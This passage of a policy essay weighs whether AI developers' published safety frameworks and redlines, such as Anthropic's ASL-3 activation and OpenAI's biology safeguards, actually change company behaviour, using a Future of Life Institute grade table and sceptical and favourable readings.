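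The August delay to GPT-6 Astra better fits a published threshold, but it came right after the break-in and two months after the government suspended a rival's model.

### The best case for a redline

The most convincing example is older and less dramatic: Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to activate ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

Apart from Anthropic's policy, most of the usual explanations for the protections are weak. No law yet required them, and no embarrassing accident had occurred. Few customers can have asked for classifiers that make the product more expensive to run and sometimes block legitimate biologists. The evidence of danger was ambiguous enough that a company without a policy could easily have waited for something firmer. The measures Anthropic adopted were also broadly the ones it had described in advance for a model at that level. OpenAI took a similar step in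 July, when it applied its High safeguards for biology to its ChatGPT agent without definitive proof that the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic kept the promise only in part, because it changed its security standard at the last minute and its classifiers never screened some contractor conversations. Its policy seems the simpler explanation for why it acted on that model, in that form, and on such thin evidence, though it might have built the classifiers anyway, since its leaders had talked about biological weapons for years.

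xAI released Grok 4 during the same few months, in the same legal conditions, with a draft framework of its own and no model card. Having a redline on paper was evidently not enough to produce the same behaviour.

### Developers with and without a policy

Comparing developers that have a framework with capable developers that don't might isolate the framework's effect. The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison. Its overall grades can't be used for this because they include a grade for the framework itself, but its grades for "risk assessment" and "current harms" are more suitable. "Risk assessment" covers the tests that companies actually carry out, and "current harms" covers safety benchmarks and known incidents, among other things.

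| Developer | Published framework | Signed at Seoul | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D− | F |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | F | C− |
| Mistral | No | Yes | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | F | C− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | D− |

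Every developer with a framework did better on risk assessment than every developer without one, though xAI did so only narrowly. The pattern does not hold for current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework, both did better than Meta and xAI. This is roughly what one would expect if frameworks lead companies to test for catastrophic dangers and do little about anything else.

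The comparison can't prove that, however. A company that takes the danger seriously will probably both run tests and write a framework, in which case neither causes the other. The developers with frameworks are all American, most are richer than the other four, and they face different laws, competitors and customers. The index also rewards disclosure, so a Chinese company that tested its models carefully and reported only to its regulator would appear to have done nothing. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations.

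The table suggests that signing the Seoul pledge achieves little by itself. Z.ai and Mistral signed it but had published no framework, and their overall scores average 0.61 on the institute's scale. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never signed, average 0.67.

### The sceptical reading

A sceptic could argue that companies keep redlines while they are easy to keep and rewrite them once they begin to restrict what the companies want to do. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause, just as their models were reaching the levels at which a pause might be needed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the institute's index that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

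On this view, the delays and restrictions are what any prudent business does with a hazardous product. The frameworks earn goodwill, reassure employees and give politicians a reason to wait. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how companies can sustain this because they define what safety means, assess themselves against that definition and interpret the results. There is also no clear public case of a developer permanently abandoning an important model because it had crossed a biological or cyber redline.

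Companies have sometimes reached unwelcome conclusions that they could have avoided, which is hard for a sceptic to explain. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical although the evidence left room for argument, and Anthropic did much the same with ASL-3. Anthropic also disclosed the gap in its classifiers, which outsiders might never have discovered.

Candour is sometimes good for a company's reputation, as a sceptic can point out. But if the sceptic takes broken promises as evidence that redlines are empty and dismisses kept promises as public relations, nothing a company does could count against that view.

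### The favourable reading

Supporters of redlines can reply that critics overlook a framework's main effect, which is on decisions made inside the company long before a release. The company has to decide what to test for and run the tests, and an executive who wants to ignore a bad result has to overrule a written policy that colleagues have read. Stelling and colleagues lend this some support by suggesting that current frameworks may work better for internal improvement than for holding companies to account. Even *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which judges the voluntary system harshly, acknowledges that several laboratories have delayed or restricted models after internal evaluations.

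Supporters can also defend the rewriting. The first policies set rules for dangers that nobody had yet observed, so some of those rules were bound to be wrong. A company that drops a promise it cannot keep and explains why at length, as Anthropic did in February 2026, is at least being honest. The number of developers with such policies has also grown from one to twelve, and lawmakers in California and Europe have based legal duties on policies that companies first wrote voluntarily.

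This explains ASL-3 better than the sceptic can, but it doesn't easily explain the direction of the changes. If companies were only learning from experience, one would expect them to have tightened some of their promises to stop and loosened others, but four leading developers have all loosened theirs. Learning also doesn't explain why companies leave so many of the changes out of their own accounts.

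The break-in at Hugging Face is even harder for supporters to explain, because the internal process they consider the main benefit failed. OpenAI had a framework, a Safety Advisory Group and nearly three years of practice at rating its models, but it still misjudged what one of them could do and ran it without monitoring.
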